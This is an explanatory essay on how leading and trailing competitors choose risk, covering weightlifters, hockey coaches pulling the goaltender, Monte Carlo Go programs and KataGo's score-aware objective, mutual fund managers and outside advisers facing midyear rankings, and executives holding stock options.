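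Nishihata and Otani measure pressure as the gap between a lifter's best lift so far that day and the weight that the rival immediately above or below is attempting. Lifters can't yet know what the rival above will declare, so the measure uses a prediction based on that rival's record. For each extra kilogram in the gap to the rival above, lifters declared 0.45 kg more in the second attempt and 0.41 kg more in the third. The gap to the rival below had a much smaller effect, 0.11 kg and 0.06 kg. Men responded to the rival above more strongly than women did.

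This agrees with the Olympic data in that lifters take more risk when there is someone just ahead to catch. It does not test whether risk peaks at a certain place in the ranking, because the measure is the gap to the neighbours rather than the rank. The gap also depends on the lifter's own best lift that day, so a lifter having a bad day faces a wider gap for reasons unrelated to the rival.

Lifters threatened from below behaved differently in the two sports. The Olympic lifters with a close rival behind and nobody close ahead announced lower weights, as a leader playing safe would. The bench pressers announced slightly heavier ones. In Nishihata and Otani's model, a lifter whose rival below has declared a heavier weight can keep their place only by beating that weight, so protecting a position may require a riskier lift.

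On the third attempt, lifters were about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed if the rival below had just passed their best lift, and 3 to 4 points less likely if they were trying to pass the rival above. Nishihata and Otani suggest that people work harder to avoid losing a place than to gain one.

### Pulling the goaltender

An ice hockey team normally plays with five skaters and a goaltender. A team losing near the end of a game may replace the goaltender with a sixth skater, which is called pulling the goalie. The team then scores more often, but its opponent can shoot at an empty net.

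*Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when a trailing ice hockey team should replace its goaltender with an extra attacker. It uses scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. With both goaltenders on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When the trailing team pulls its goaltender, its chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

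The trailing team therefore gives up about 0.14 goals a minute on average in exchange for an almost fivefold rise in the variance of the goal difference over any short period. A team that is one goal down needs to score soon, and conceding a second goal does it almost no further harm, because a two-goal defeat earns the same zero points in the league table as a one-goal defeat.

The table shows the trade-off, for a team one goal down, between keeping its goaltender throughout and playing without one until somebody scores. For each choice, it gives the chance that either side scores before the end and the chance that the trailing team scores first and so draws level.

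| Time left | Any goal, goaltender in | Any goal, net empty | Draws level first, goaltender in | Draws level first, net empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8% | 32% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 21% | 69% | 10% | 22% |
| 6 minutes | 38% | 90% | 19% | 28% |
| 12 minutes | 61% | 99% | 31% | 31% |

If the trailing team keeps its goaltender in, either side is equally likely to score the next goal, but the game may end before anyone does. If it pulls the goaltender, someone will almost certainly score if enough time remains, but the trailing team gets that goal only 31% of the time. The advantage of pulling the goaltender is therefore large near the end of the game and disappears if the team does it with about twelve minutes left.

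A coach can also wait and pull the goaltender later, so a table of this kind cannot give the best moment. Asness and Brown solve for it by working backwards from the final whistle. With no time left, a win is worth 2 points, a tie about 1.5 and a loss nothing. Ten seconds earlier, the value of an empty net to a team with goal difference S is

V_out(S, t) = 0.9373 · V(S, t−10) + 0.0197 · V(S+1, t−10) + 0.0430 · V(S−1, t−10)

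and the value of keeping the goaltender is

V_in(S, t) = 0.9870 · V(S, t−10) + 0.0065 · V(S+1, t−10) + 0.0065 · V(S−1, t−10).

V is the larger of the two, and t is the number of seconds left. Repeating the calculation backward through the game in ten-second steps shows when the empty net becomes the better choice. As long as a tie is better than a loss, its exact value doesn't affect the answer for a trailing team, because the goaltender can return once the scores are level.

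A team that is one goal down should pull its goaltender with 6:10 left. A team that is two down should do so with 13:00 left, put the goaltender back if it scores, and pull again at 6:10 if it is still one behind. A team that is three down should pull before the end of the second of three periods. Compared with never pulling, the best policy adds about 0.05 points a game, or roughly 4 points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, two teams that missed the playoffs would have made them with 4 more points.

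The best times depend on the scoring rates. If the trailing team's chance of scoring with its goalie pulled were a quarter lower, at 1.48% in ten seconds instead of 1.97%, a team one goal down should pull the goalie with about 4:00 left. That chance would have to be 60% lower before waiting until the last minute made sense. The earlier studies summarised by Asness and Brown mostly put the best time between about one and a half and four minutes from the end, though Zaman (2001) gives 8:07 when the puck is near the opponent's goal. All of them recommend pulling the goalie earlier than coaches usually did.

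The model assumes two average teams and constant scoring rates. Its empty-net figures come from 2,206 minutes that coaches chose themselves, mostly at the end of games and perhaps when their team had the puck. Six minutes of empty-net play against a fresh opponent might go worse. This is a reason to doubt the 6:10 figure, but coaches usually wait until a little over a minute remains, so the model could be well off and they would still be pulling the goalie too late.

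### Why coaches wait

Coaches have been slow to adopt the advice to pull the goaltender earlier. In the 1980 Olympics the Soviet team trailed the United States 4–3 for the last ten minutes and never pulled its goaltender, because its coach did not believe in the tactic. According to the analyst Meghan Hall's figures in The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, NHL teams pulled their goaltenders with an average of 1:13 left in 2013–14 and 1:37 left in the period to March 2021, with a high of 1:46 in 2019–20. Teams with an empty net erased one-goal deficits 13.5% of the time in 2013–14 and 18.1% of the time in 2021.

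Later figures count empty-net goals, not when coaches pulled the goaltender. According to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*, they rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% in the first quarter of 2024–25. *NHL GMs encouraged by lots of offense, parity*, a league report from later that season, counted 432 in 1,064 games, on pace for a record. Nets stood empty for an average of 1:13 of the last ten minutes, but that figure doesn't show when coaches first pulled the goaltender. Teams seem to be taking this gamble more often, but even the highest average pull time reported here is less than a third of what Asness and Brown recommend.

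Asness and Brown's main explanation is that clubs judge coaches on whether they look competent as well as on results. A coach who pulls the goaltender ten minutes from the end at 0–2 and loses 0–5 will be widely criticized, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 1–2 can blame bad luck. A heavy defeat is no worse for the team than a narrow one, but it is worse for the coach, who therefore still has something to lose when the team does not. They also speculate that coaches don't want to spoil the end of a game for the spectators by conceding early.

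*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* studied professional teams in a two-stage tournament in which one side began with an advantage. It found no support for the prediction that the side behind takes more risk in the final stage.

### Go programs

A Go program has no reputation to protect. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the larger total wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. From about 2006 the strongest programs chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from each candidate move and favours the moves that lead to the most wins, whatever the margin.

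Go programs designed to maximize their chance of winning became known for giving away points in small, safe-looking exchanges when they were well ahead, and winning by a narrow margin. When they were well behind, they made threats that any competent opponent would answer, and fell further behind with each one. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. In the game it lost, it played a series of such moves once its position had collapsed.

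Both habits follow from counting only wins. Suppose a program is 20 points ahead. One move keeps the lead and wins 99.0% of simulated games, while another gives up 5 points to settle a risky corner and wins 99.3%. The program plays the second move, as a leader protecting a win would. This is correct if the simulations are accurate, but the smaller lead is easier to lose if they are wrong about another part of the board.

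Now suppose the program is 10 points behind. A quiet move wins 3% of simulated games. A threat wins outright if the opponent ignores it, and otherwise loses 2 points and leaves a 2% chance of winning. If the simulated opponent ignores the threat one time in twenty, the threat appears to win about 7% of games. A strong opponent always answers it, so playing the threat cuts the program's chance from 3% to 2%. More variance does help a competitor who is behind, but this threat adds variance only in the program's simulations, where the opponent sometimes ignores it.

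Petr Baudiš proposed a remedy in *Balancing MCTS by Dynamically Adjusting the Komi Value* (2011). The program changes the compensation points (komi) used in its search. When it is behind, it searches as if it had been given extra points, so that the simulated game is close again and moves that lose 2 points for nothing look bad. When it is ahead, it searches as if it owed points, so it keeps playing for more. The adjustment has to fade before the end of the game, because a program that is 10 points behind in the closing moves must find 10 real points.

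KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), includes the score margin in its objective. Its search still aims mainly to win, but a smaller term rewards a better expected score, measured relative to the score it already expects and levelling off for large differences. The search therefore penalizes moves that lose points, such as a pointless threat in a losing position or a 5-point gift in a winning one. AlphaGo Zero (2017), a successor to AlphaGo, had still learned from wins and losses alone, so the change came from the choice of objective and not simply from stronger play. KataGo has since become a standard tool for analysing human games, where a program that ignores the margin is a poor guide.

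The old Go programs played safe when they were ahead and gambled when they were behind, although they felt no pressure or pride. The prize alone can therefore produce this pattern. Pressure and reputation seem to be additional influences on lifters and coaches.

### Losses that stay inside the game

The rules of all three games limit the damage from a failed gamble. A lifter who misses loses one attempt out of six. A hockey team that concedes an empty-net goal was probably going to lose anyway, and its goal difference matters only as a final tie-breaker between teams level on points. A Go program starts the next game with an empty board. Asness and Brown remark that poor strategy in sport "causes no net harm", whereas an investor who loses 5% this quarter has 5% less from then on.

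Researchers can use sport to measure how much risk a trailing competitor chooses, but only among options that the rules have already made safe for everyone else. A hockey coach can remove the goaltender but cannot bet the club's property on the result. A fund manager who is behind in June also chooses how much risk to take, but with other people's savings.

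## Mutual fund managers at midyear

A mutual fund pools many investors' savings to buy shares or other securities. The company that runs it usually charges a fixed percentage of the money in the fund. At 1%, a $1 billion fund brings in $10 million a year, and each additional dollar adds one cent. This fee resembles Anna's piece rate, and by itself it gives a manager no reason to gamble.

Fund managers have a reason to gamble because investors move their money according to past results. The flow–performance relation is the link between a fund's return or rank and the new money it then receives. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, and Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, found that investors put a lot of money into the funds with the best results but are slow to withdraw it from the worst. Chen and colleagues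 found a similar pattern in American data from 1999 to 2022. New money enlarged the top twentieth of funds by nearly 12% over the following year, and flows rose most steeply within the top fifth.

Suppose that a $1 billion fund with a flat 1% fee gains 12% in new money if it finishes at the top of its category, gains nothing in the middle and loses 4% at the bottom. The top finish adds $1.2 million a year to the company's fees, and the bottom finish subtracts $0.4 million. A manager on course for the middle who takes an even gamble between top and bottom therefore adds $0.4 million a year on average, even if the gamble doesn't raise the fund's average return. The company's payoff is convex in the fund's performance, although the fee is a flat percentage of assets. A manager on course for the bottom has even less to lose by gambling.

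Chen and colleagues cite Kim (2019), which shows that fund flows are most convex in year-end rankings. The calendar year therefore acts as a contest with a known end date, and managers can check their rank at midyear.

### The midyear test

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, asked whether managers who are behind at midyear then take more risk. They studied 334 growth-oriented American funds with data from 1976 to 1991. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), who describe the method in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, report that the tests covered 1980–1991.

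For each fund and year, Brown and colleagues calculated the return over the first seven months and a risk ratio, which is the standard deviation of monthly returns in the last five months divided by the standard deviation in the first seven. A ratio of 1.2 means that the fund became 20% more volatile. They then split the funds at the median of each measure into four groups. If managers ignore their interim rank, each group should hold about 25% of the funds. If trailing managers raise risk relative to leaders, more than 25% should fall into the group with a low return and a high risk ratio.

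The share in that group grew over the sample, from 22.4% in 1980–1982 to 31.2% in 1989–1991. Because both splits are at the median, this share determines the other three. The table shows the four groups for 1989–1991.

| | Risk ratio above the median | Risk ratio below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing at the interim date | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Leading at the interim date | 18.8% | 31.2% |

About 62% of the trailers were in the half of funds with the higher risk ratios, compared with 38% of the leaders. In the early 1980s only 45% of the trailers were in that half, and the finding for the whole period depends on its last six years. Brown and colleagues linked the change to the growth of the industry and to investors' increasing interest in fund performance.

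The test compares funds with one another, so a trailing fund whose volatility falls by 5% lands in the high-ratio half if most other funds' volatility falls by 10%. The 31.2% figure therefore cannot show whether trailing funds raised their volatility or leading funds lowered theirs.

### A hundred funds that count as ten

Goriaev and colleagues repeated the test on 811 growth funds over 1976–1994. Funds that were behind at midyear were significantly more likely than leading funds to have high risk ratios in every year from 1987 to 1991, but the reverse was true in 1977, 1978, 1983 and 1993. Over the whole period, the two groups did not differ.

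Results that are significant in both directions suggest a fault in the test. Brown and colleagues judged significance with the statistic

Q = 16N(f − 0.25)²

where N is the number of funds and f is the share in the low-return, high-ratio group. With 334 funds, any f above 27.7% counts as statistically significant, because if managers ignored the standings, chance would move f that far from 25%, in either direction, only one time in twenty. The calculation treats each fund as a separate piece of evidence. But many funds hold similar shares, and funds in one company often share research. If computer shares become turbulent in the autumn, the risk ratios of every fund that holds them rise together. Suppose the 334 funds moved in blocks of ten. There would be only about 33 independent observations, and f would have to exceed 33.5% to count as significant.

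Goriaev and colleagues measured how strongly the funds' returns moved together and simulated 10,000 versions of each year in which no manager reacted to the standings. Compared with these simulations, the actual results were significant in only one of the 19 years, which is what chance alone would produce. A regression estimating how risk changes with return, after adjusting for other factors, gave significant results in two years. These findings show that 19 years of data on hundreds of funds contain much less evidence than they appear to, but they do not prove that managers ignore the standings.

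The volatility figures are also imprecise. A standard deviation calculated from six monthly returns is typically wrong by about a third, compared with about 6% for one calculated from 125 daily returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns for 230 American funds from 1985 to 1995. He reproduced the pattern that Brown and colleagues had found when he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, but not when he used the daily returns directly.

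Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, a tendency for one day's return to resemble the previous day's. If successive daily returns have a correlation of 0.1, gains and losses cancel less over a month, and the monthly standard deviation is about 9% higher than if the days were independent. When autocorrelation changes between spring and autumn, a fund's monthly volatility changes too, even if its manager does nothing. Researchers disagree about whether daily or monthly data are better for these tests. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) reports a later finding by Goriaev and colleagues that autocorrelation affects tests with monthly data less than tests with daily data.

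### Years in which leaders gamble

Some researchers tried to explain the contrary years by asking why leaders would gamble. In Taylor's (2003) game, the leading fund protects its lead by copying the trailing fund's bet.

Hallahan and Faff's *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds* uses Australian retirement funds from 1989 to 2001 to test two predictions drawn from Taylor's work. If managers compete with a share index, which does not react to them, those who are behind gamble and the leaders protect their position by holding the index. If managers compete with one another, the leaders gamble. Australia is useful to study because its tax year ends in June, newspapers also rank funds by calendar year, and some fund companies close their accounts in September.

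When they compared funds with the index, they found some evidence that trailing managers gambled, mostly over calendar years. When they compared funds with the median fund, they found better evidence that leading managers gambled, mostly over tax years. They took this as a sign that managers respond to the two deadlines that investors and the press watch. But the pattern was uneven, and a researcher who tries two benchmarks, three calendars and several interim dates will find some support for most theories.

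Jans and Otten studied 422 British funds and found that trailing funds raised their risk more than leading funds did from 1989 to 1996, but leading funds raised theirs more from 1997 to 2003. They suggest that managers of leading funds learned from Brown and colleagues' 1996 paper to expect trailing managers to take more risk, and began to match them.

The American evidence does not fit this explanation. Goriaev and colleagues found that leaders took more risk in some years, as early as 1977. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, found that leading American funds raised risk relative to trailing ones in 1991–2000, and the reverse in 2001–2010. If managers had learned from the 1996 paper, these patterns should have appeared in the opposite order. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no tournament behaviour of either kind among global and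 international funds.

### How sorting imitates gambling

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, offered a simpler explanation for the conflicting results. When researchers sort funds by their return in the first half of the year, they also sort them by risk.

Suppose 100 funds normally have a volatility of 15%. In the first half of the year, by chance, 50 of them have a volatility of 20% and the other 50 have a volatility of 10%. In the second half all of them return to 15%, and no manager has looked at the standings. The ratio of second-half to first-half volatility is then 15/20, or 0.75, for the first 50 funds and 15/10, or 1.5, for the other 50.

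If share prices rise in the first half, the riskier funds tend to rise further, so most of them lead at midyear. If prices fall, most of them trail. The table assumes that 35 of the 50 risky funds lead after a rise and 15 after a fall.

| | Risk ratio | Leading after a rise | Trailing after a rise | Leading after a fall | Trailing after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky in the first half (50 funds) | 0.75 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
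| Quiet in the first half (50 funds) | 1.5 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 15 |

After a rise, 35% of all funds are trailers with a high risk ratio, more than Brown and colleagues found in any period. After a fall, the figure is 15%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that trailers gamble after a rise and leaders gamble after a fall, when every fund has only drifted back to its normal level of risk. Statisticians call this drift mean reversion, and Schwarz calls the error it causes a sorting bias. *Are There Tournaments In Mutual Funds?*, a master's thesis by Assibey-Yeboah and Jiao (2016), also found that sorting bias produced apparent tournaments, and that their appearance was closely tied to rising and falling markets.

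After correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind at midyear raised their risk in the second half. The result no longer depended on whether the market had risen or fallen in the first half, as one would expect if the correction had removed the source of the reversals.

An easier correction is to compare only funds that had the same volatility in the first half. In the example, this removes the false pattern because every risky fund has a ratio of 0.75, whether it leads or trails. A regression can do the same by including first-half volatility as a variable, as some early studies did. Karoui and Meier argue that controlling for first-half volatility removes most of the bias and works as well as Schwarz's more complicated method. Sorting bias therefore casts most doubt on the four-group test.

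### Shares that become riskier by themselves

Even a corrected test measures the volatility of a fund's returns, and a manager controls only part of that. Shares that have fallen in price tend to become more volatile afterwards. One explanation is that when a company's shares lose value, its debts become larger relative to what shareholders own, so the same change in its business moves the share price by a larger percentage. A fund holding mostly shares that did badly in the spring may therefore become more volatile in the autumn even if its manager makes no trades.

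Karoui and Meier tested this with 5,565 actively managed American funds from 1991 to 2010, and compared them with 570 index funds, which copy a market index and whose managers cannot choose to take more risk. Over the whole period, better-ranked active funds had slightly smaller increases in risk. Moving up a tenth of the ranking lowered the change in monthly standard deviation by only 0.06 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Index funds showed the same tendency, with a larger but equally uncertain estimate, and individual shares showed it more strongly than active funds.

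Karoui and Meier separated the effect of a manager's trading on a fund's risk from the effect of changes in the volatility of the shares it already held. Suppose a fund's monthly volatility rises from 4% in the first half of the year to 6% in the second. If the shares it held the previous December would have gone from 4% to 5.8% without any trading, trading accounts for only 0.2 points of the increase. In their data, changes in the volatility of the December portfolio accounted for about 66% of the variation in funds' risk changes. The part due to trading was unrelated to first-half performance.

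This is strong evidence against the older tests, but it does not rule out a deliberate choice. Karoui and Meier concede that a manager may notice the portfolio becoming riskier and leave it alone because they like the result. They also found that trading in the first half of the year had a small effect on later risk, in the direction tournament theory predicts.

Another possibility is that earlier studies looked at the wrong kind of risk. A manager who wants to beat other funds or an index needs returns that differ from theirs, and can get them without making the fund more volatile overall. Tracking error, the variability of a fund's return relative to its benchmark index, measures this kind of risk. Chen and Pennacchi (2009) found that trailing funds raise their tracking error but not necessarily their total volatility.

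Suppose the market has a volatility of 15% and a fund moves with it one for one. The fund's own share choices add independent risk of 5%, so its total volatility is √(15² + 5²), or 15.8%, and its tracking error is 5%. The manager then moves a fifth of the money into cash and makes riskier choices with the rest, raising the independent risk to 10%. The market component falls to 12%, and total volatility is √(12² + 10²), or 15.6%. The cash contributes 3% to tracking error and the share choices contribute 10%, for a total of √(3² + 10²), or 10.4%. Researchers who measured only total volatility would find a slight fall in risk, although the fund's tracking error had roughly doubled.

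### The newest evidence on who moves

Chen and colleagues measured risk in both ways. Their data contain 58,419 yearly observations of funds from 1999 to 2022. They sorted funds into twelve styles, such as large growth companies, and treated each style in each year as a separate contest. Leaders were the top fifth of funds at the end of June, and trailers were the bottom fifth. Using daily returns, they subtracted each fund's annualised volatility for January to June from its annualised volatility for July to December, instead of using a ratio.

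Funds in the middle became less volatile by 1.98 percentage points. Leaders' volatility fell by a further 0.42 points, and trailers' by a further 0.34. These adjustments are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%, but both groups moved towards safety relative to the middle. On these figures, comparing trailers only with leaders would make trailers look slightly riskier, as Brown and colleagues found, although trailers had not taken on more risk.

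Within the leading group, funds cut volatility by 0.63 points more for each extra percentage point of return above the cutoff for the top fifth. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fund that leads by 10 points and cuts volatility by 6.3 points more than others in the group, but such leads are rare. The median leader was 1.53 points ahead of the cutoff in June, and a fund at the 95th percentile was 3.35 points ahead. This implies that the fund at the 95th percentile would cut volatility by about 1.15 points more than the median leader.

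The pattern also grew stronger towards December. The table shows the difference between the change in the leaders' volatility and the change for funds in the middle, by the date on which Chen and colleagues ranked the funds.

| Position | Standings at start of July | Start of September | Start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% but outside the top 10% | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| Top 10% but outside the top 5% | +0.01 | −0.42 | −1.14 |
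| Top 5% | −1.90 | −1.96 | −2.27 |

In July, only the top 5% of funds had cut their risk. By December, funds ranked slightly lower were doing so too. This is close to what the theory of locking in predicts. A small lead over many rivals is not worth protecting early, but it becomes safer as rivals have less time to overtake.

Trailing managers cut risk, and the further behind they were, the more they cut. This contradicts the model, in which they should keep taking as much risk as they can. Chen and colleagues suggest that trailing managers may fear dismissal. By the last months of the year, their extra cut had shrunk and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it did not turn into an increase.

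Mean reversion could also produce part of this pattern. Suppose again that half of the 100 funds have a first-half volatility of 20% and half have 10%, and that the market neither rises nor falls. Risky funds are more likely to finish at either extreme, so they make up about 70% of the top fifth and 70% of the bottom fifth, but only 37% of the funds in between. If every fund's volatility then returns to 15%, average volatility in both outer groups falls by about 3.3 points relative to the middle, even though no manager has reacted to their fund's rank. The funds with the largest leads would also show the largest falls in volatility.

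Chen and colleagues recognise the danger, but report that the results are similar after adjusting for the market and other common sources of risk, and that extreme leaders cut their risk more than extreme trailers did. Simple mean reversion in a flat market would affect both groups alike, and would not easily explain why leaders cut more as December approached while trailers' cuts faded. The evidence that leaders locked in their lead is therefore stronger than the evidence that trailers deliberately reduced risk, since the trailers' smaller cuts could be largely an effect of sorting.

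### Bonuses and dismissals

So far the prize has been new money from investors. The fund manager may face a different payoff, because the management company decides how to pay its managers and when to dismiss them.

Many managers earn a bonus that depends on beating a benchmark, and a poor year cannot push the bonus below zero. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019) found that such contracts encourage risk-shifting. *The Risk of Outsourcing*, a later paper by Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, confirms the pattern in data on American equity funds from 1999 to 2024. The closer a fund's midyear return was to the benchmark, whether above or below it, the more the fund raised its risk in the second half of the year.

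This differs from the prediction for a contest with a few prizes at the top, where the manager in last place has the most reason to gamble. With a bonus, a manager 15 points behind the benchmark has almost no chance of earning anything, even by taking much more risk. A manager level with the benchmark earns a bonus if the fund then beats it and loses nothing if the fund falls behind.

Fear of dismissal can have the opposite effect. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that when the risk of losing their jobs was low, managers of poorly performing funds increased their funds' risk relative to managers of successful ones. When it was high, trailing managers often cut risk. To measure the risk managers intended to take, the study calculated how volatile each fund's midyear holdings would be if every share kept its first-half volatility. This prevented market turbulence later in the year from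 being mistaken for a manager's decision.

The results make sense if we consider where the dismissal line falls in the ranking. Suppose a company dismisses the managers in its bottom tenth. A manager at the 20th percentile is far behind the leaders in the contest for new money but above the dismissal line, so more variance makes dismissal more likely. But the threat of dismissal gives a manager already below the line a reason to gamble. Lee and colleagues cite Khorana (2001), who found that managers threatened with replacement took more risk.

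Qiu (2003) also found that the risk of dismissal and shared management of a fund both weakened trailing managers' incentive to gamble. Managers just behind the top funds had more reason to raise risk than those at the top, who tended to lock in their position. So managers may be most tempted to gamble when a prize is within reach, as it was for the weightlifter in sixth place.

### An adviser who can lose the contract

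Lee and colleagues study a payoff that changes even more abruptly. Many fund companies hire an external adviser to choose investments. In 2024, external advisers managed more than 30% of American equity funds, with about $0.74 trillion in assets. These advisers normally receive a fixed percentage of the assets, and fewer than 5% have fees tied to performance. But the fund company can end the contract, usually without a shareholder vote. In Lee and colleagues' sample, poor performance raised the chance of closure by 60% more for an outsourced fund than for one managed in-house. More than 90% of the advisers had three contracts or fewer, so losing one could eliminate a large part of their business.

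Outsourced funds shifted risk about twice as strongly as in-house funds when performance was close to the benchmark. The estimated rate at which risk-shifting falls off as a fund's return moves away from the benchmark was −1.643 for outsourced funds and −0.853 for in-house funds.

Lee and colleagues compare the adviser's contract to a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a price finishes above a set level and nothing otherwise. Here the price is the fund's return and the level is the benchmark. The fee continues only if the adviser keeps the contract. The important quantity is the option's vega, which is how much its value rises when volatility rises.

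Suppose the adviser keeps the contract if the fund ends the year ahead of its benchmark. At midyear the fund is d points ahead, with d negative if it is behind, and its return relative to the benchmark over the rest of the year follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance of keeping the contract is

P = Φ(d/σ).

This formula gives Anna's chance of catching Ben when he takes no risk. The table shows what happens if the adviser doubles σ from 3 points to 6. For comparison, the last column gives the effect on an ordinary bonus that pays one unit for each point above the benchmark and nothing below it.

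| Position at midyear | Keeps contract, σ = 3 | Keeps contract, σ = 6 | Change in chance | Change in average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points behind | 0.0% | 2.3% | +2.3 | +0.05 |
| 6 points behind | 2.3% | 15.9% | +13.6 | +0.47 |
| 3 points behind | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 | +0.94 |
| Level | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | +1.20 |
| 3 points ahead | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 | +0.94 |
| 6 points ahead | 97.7% | 84.1% | −13.6 | +0.47 |

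The all-or-nothing option explains why advisers far behind the benchmark gamble little, since even doubling their risk would rarely save their contracts. It also explains why advisers slightly behind are tempted to gamble. An adviser 3 points behind can nearly double the chance of keeping the contract by taking more risk.

Lee and colleagues also argue that the temptation to take extra risk peaks near the benchmark and fades on both sides. The simple option does not quite explain this pattern, because under it extra risk has no value to an adviser exactly level with the benchmark and harms one who is just ahead. The ordinary bonus fits the measured pattern better, because its gain from risk is greatest at the benchmark and falls equally on either side.

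The two accounts can be reconciled if an adviser must beat the benchmark by some margin to keep the contract. An adviser who must beat the index by 3 points is 3 points behind when level with it. The adviser's fee also grows with the fund, which adds a small ordinary bonus to the all-or-nothing one of keeping the contract. Either way, comparing advisers just below the benchmark with those just above it would test the explanation better than measuring only their distance from the benchmark.

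Other evidence suggests that contracts, rather than managers' bonuses, drive the difference. Outsourced funds whose managers had performance-based pay shifted risk about as much as other outsourced funds. Advisers with more assets and more clients shifted risk less. Each contract mattered less to them, and their reputation mattered more.

Fund companies may also outsource the kinds of fund that would have been risky anyway. Lee and colleagues therefore matched outsourced funds with similar in-house ones, and also used the number of funds a company started with to predict outsourcing. Companies that started with many funds were more likely to run short of managers and hire outsiders, for reasons that should be unrelated to a particular fund's current risk. Outsourced funds again showed more risk-shifting under both methods. The second method is open to an objection, because a company's number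 of funds could affect risk without any outsourcing. Chen and colleagues cite Kempf and Ruenzi (2008), who found that managers also compete with colleagues inside the same fund company, and this contest is larger in a company with many funds.

### What investors pay

Managers who gamble do so with investors' money, and Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) found that funds that shifted their risk performed worse on average. Managers could change a fund's risk by altering how much cash it held, moving further from the benchmark or increasing its exposure to common market movements.

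Lee and colleagues found that outsourced funds returned 0.11 percentage points a quarter less than in-house ones, or about $44 a year on $10,000. The shortfall came from the funds that shifted risk heavily, so investors in those funds lost more than this average, while investors in the others lost little or nothing.

The British evidence is more favorable to trailers. Jans and Otten found that in the years when trailers raised their risk, they closed some of the gap with leaders in risk-adjusted performance. But trailers that had just been unlucky in the first half would be expected to recover some ground anyway, so the added risk may not have helped.

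Lee and colleagues examined three arrangements that might restrain an outside adviser. Some fund companies put the adviser's name in the fund's name, so that a bad result damages the adviser's reputation. Some hire a nearby adviser, who is easier to supervise. Others divide one fund among several advisers, who can watch one another. Over two-thirds of the sample used at least one, and risk-shifting was 62% lower on average in those cases.

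Funds that named their adviser or hired one nearby had less risk-shifting, whatever their performance. Funds divided among several advisers had less only when they were behind, which is when a single adviser has the most to gain from taking risks. These are associations, and careful companies may choose both better-supervised contracts and more cautious advisers. These arrangements also leave the option-like payoff in place, so an adviser a few points short of keeping the contract still gains from taking risks.

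## Executives paid in stock options

Many company executives are paid in actual options, unlike the outside adviser, whose contract only resembles one. A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, called the strike, for a period that often lasts ten years. If the share price rises above the strike, the executive can buy at the strike and keep the difference. If it stays below, the executive can let the option expire without losing money. By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half of the total pay of chief executives at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, according to Shue and Townsend (2017) in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* Their share later fell but remained above 20%.

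An option's payoff depends on the company's share price, regardless of what other companies do. Options can therefore be used to study how a convex payoff affects risk-taking without a contest. An executive is closest to being behind when holding an option that is out of the money, meaning the share price is below the strike price. An option is in the money when the share price is above the strike price, and at the money when the two are equal. Nearly all companies grant options at the money.

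### What volatility is worth

If a share price is equally likely to end at 90 or 110, an option with a strike of 100 pays either nothing or 10, an average of 5. If the price is equally likely to end at 70 or 130, the option pays either nothing or 30, an average of 15. The average share price is 100 in both cases, but the wider gamble triples the option's value because the holder collects all of the extra gain and bears none of the extra loss.

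An option grant's vega is the increase in its value when the share's annual volatility rises by one percentage point. Shue and Townsend use an example, adapted from Hall (1999), of an executive who receives 28,128 ten-year options when the share price is $100. If volatility is 32%, the grant is worth $1 million under the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of valuing options. If volatility is 42%, it is worth about $1.18 million. The grant's vega at 32% volatility is about $19,000.

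The formula gives the option's value to an investor who can trade freely and offset the risk elsewhere. Executives usually can't sell their options, and their jobs and much of their savings depend on the same company.

### Why an executive may still prefer safety

Economists often model a risk-averse person with log utility, under which every doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction. Such a person values an even chance of two levels of wealth at the square root of their product. For instance, an even chance of a wealth of 10 or 40 is worth as much to them as a certain 20, although it averages 25.

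Suppose an executive with logarithmic utility has outside wealth of 10 and one option with a strike price of 100, which is also the current share price. If the price stays there, the executive ends with 10. If the executive instead takes a gamble that is equally likely to move the price to 70 or 130, final wealth is either 10 or 40. The executive values that gamble as much as a certain 20, and so prefers it to a stable price.

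If the strike is 70 instead, the option is 30 in the money. A safe price of 100 leaves the executive with 40. The same gamble leaves either 10 or 70, which is worth the same as a certain 26.5 to the executive, who therefore prefers the safe price. The option's average payoff is 30 either way. Between prices of 70 and 130, it behaves like an ordinary share, with no convexity to offset the executive's dislike of risk.

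The executive may even turn down a gamble that shareholders want. Suppose a project would move the share price to 70 or 140 with equal probability, an average gain of 5. The executive would end with 10 or 80, which is worth the same to them as a certain 28.3, so they would rather keep 40. Brisley shows this in a model where a manager holds long-term options on shares that have risen far above the strike price and cannot exercise them early. If the options are deep enough in the money, the manager may reject a risky project that would benefit the company.

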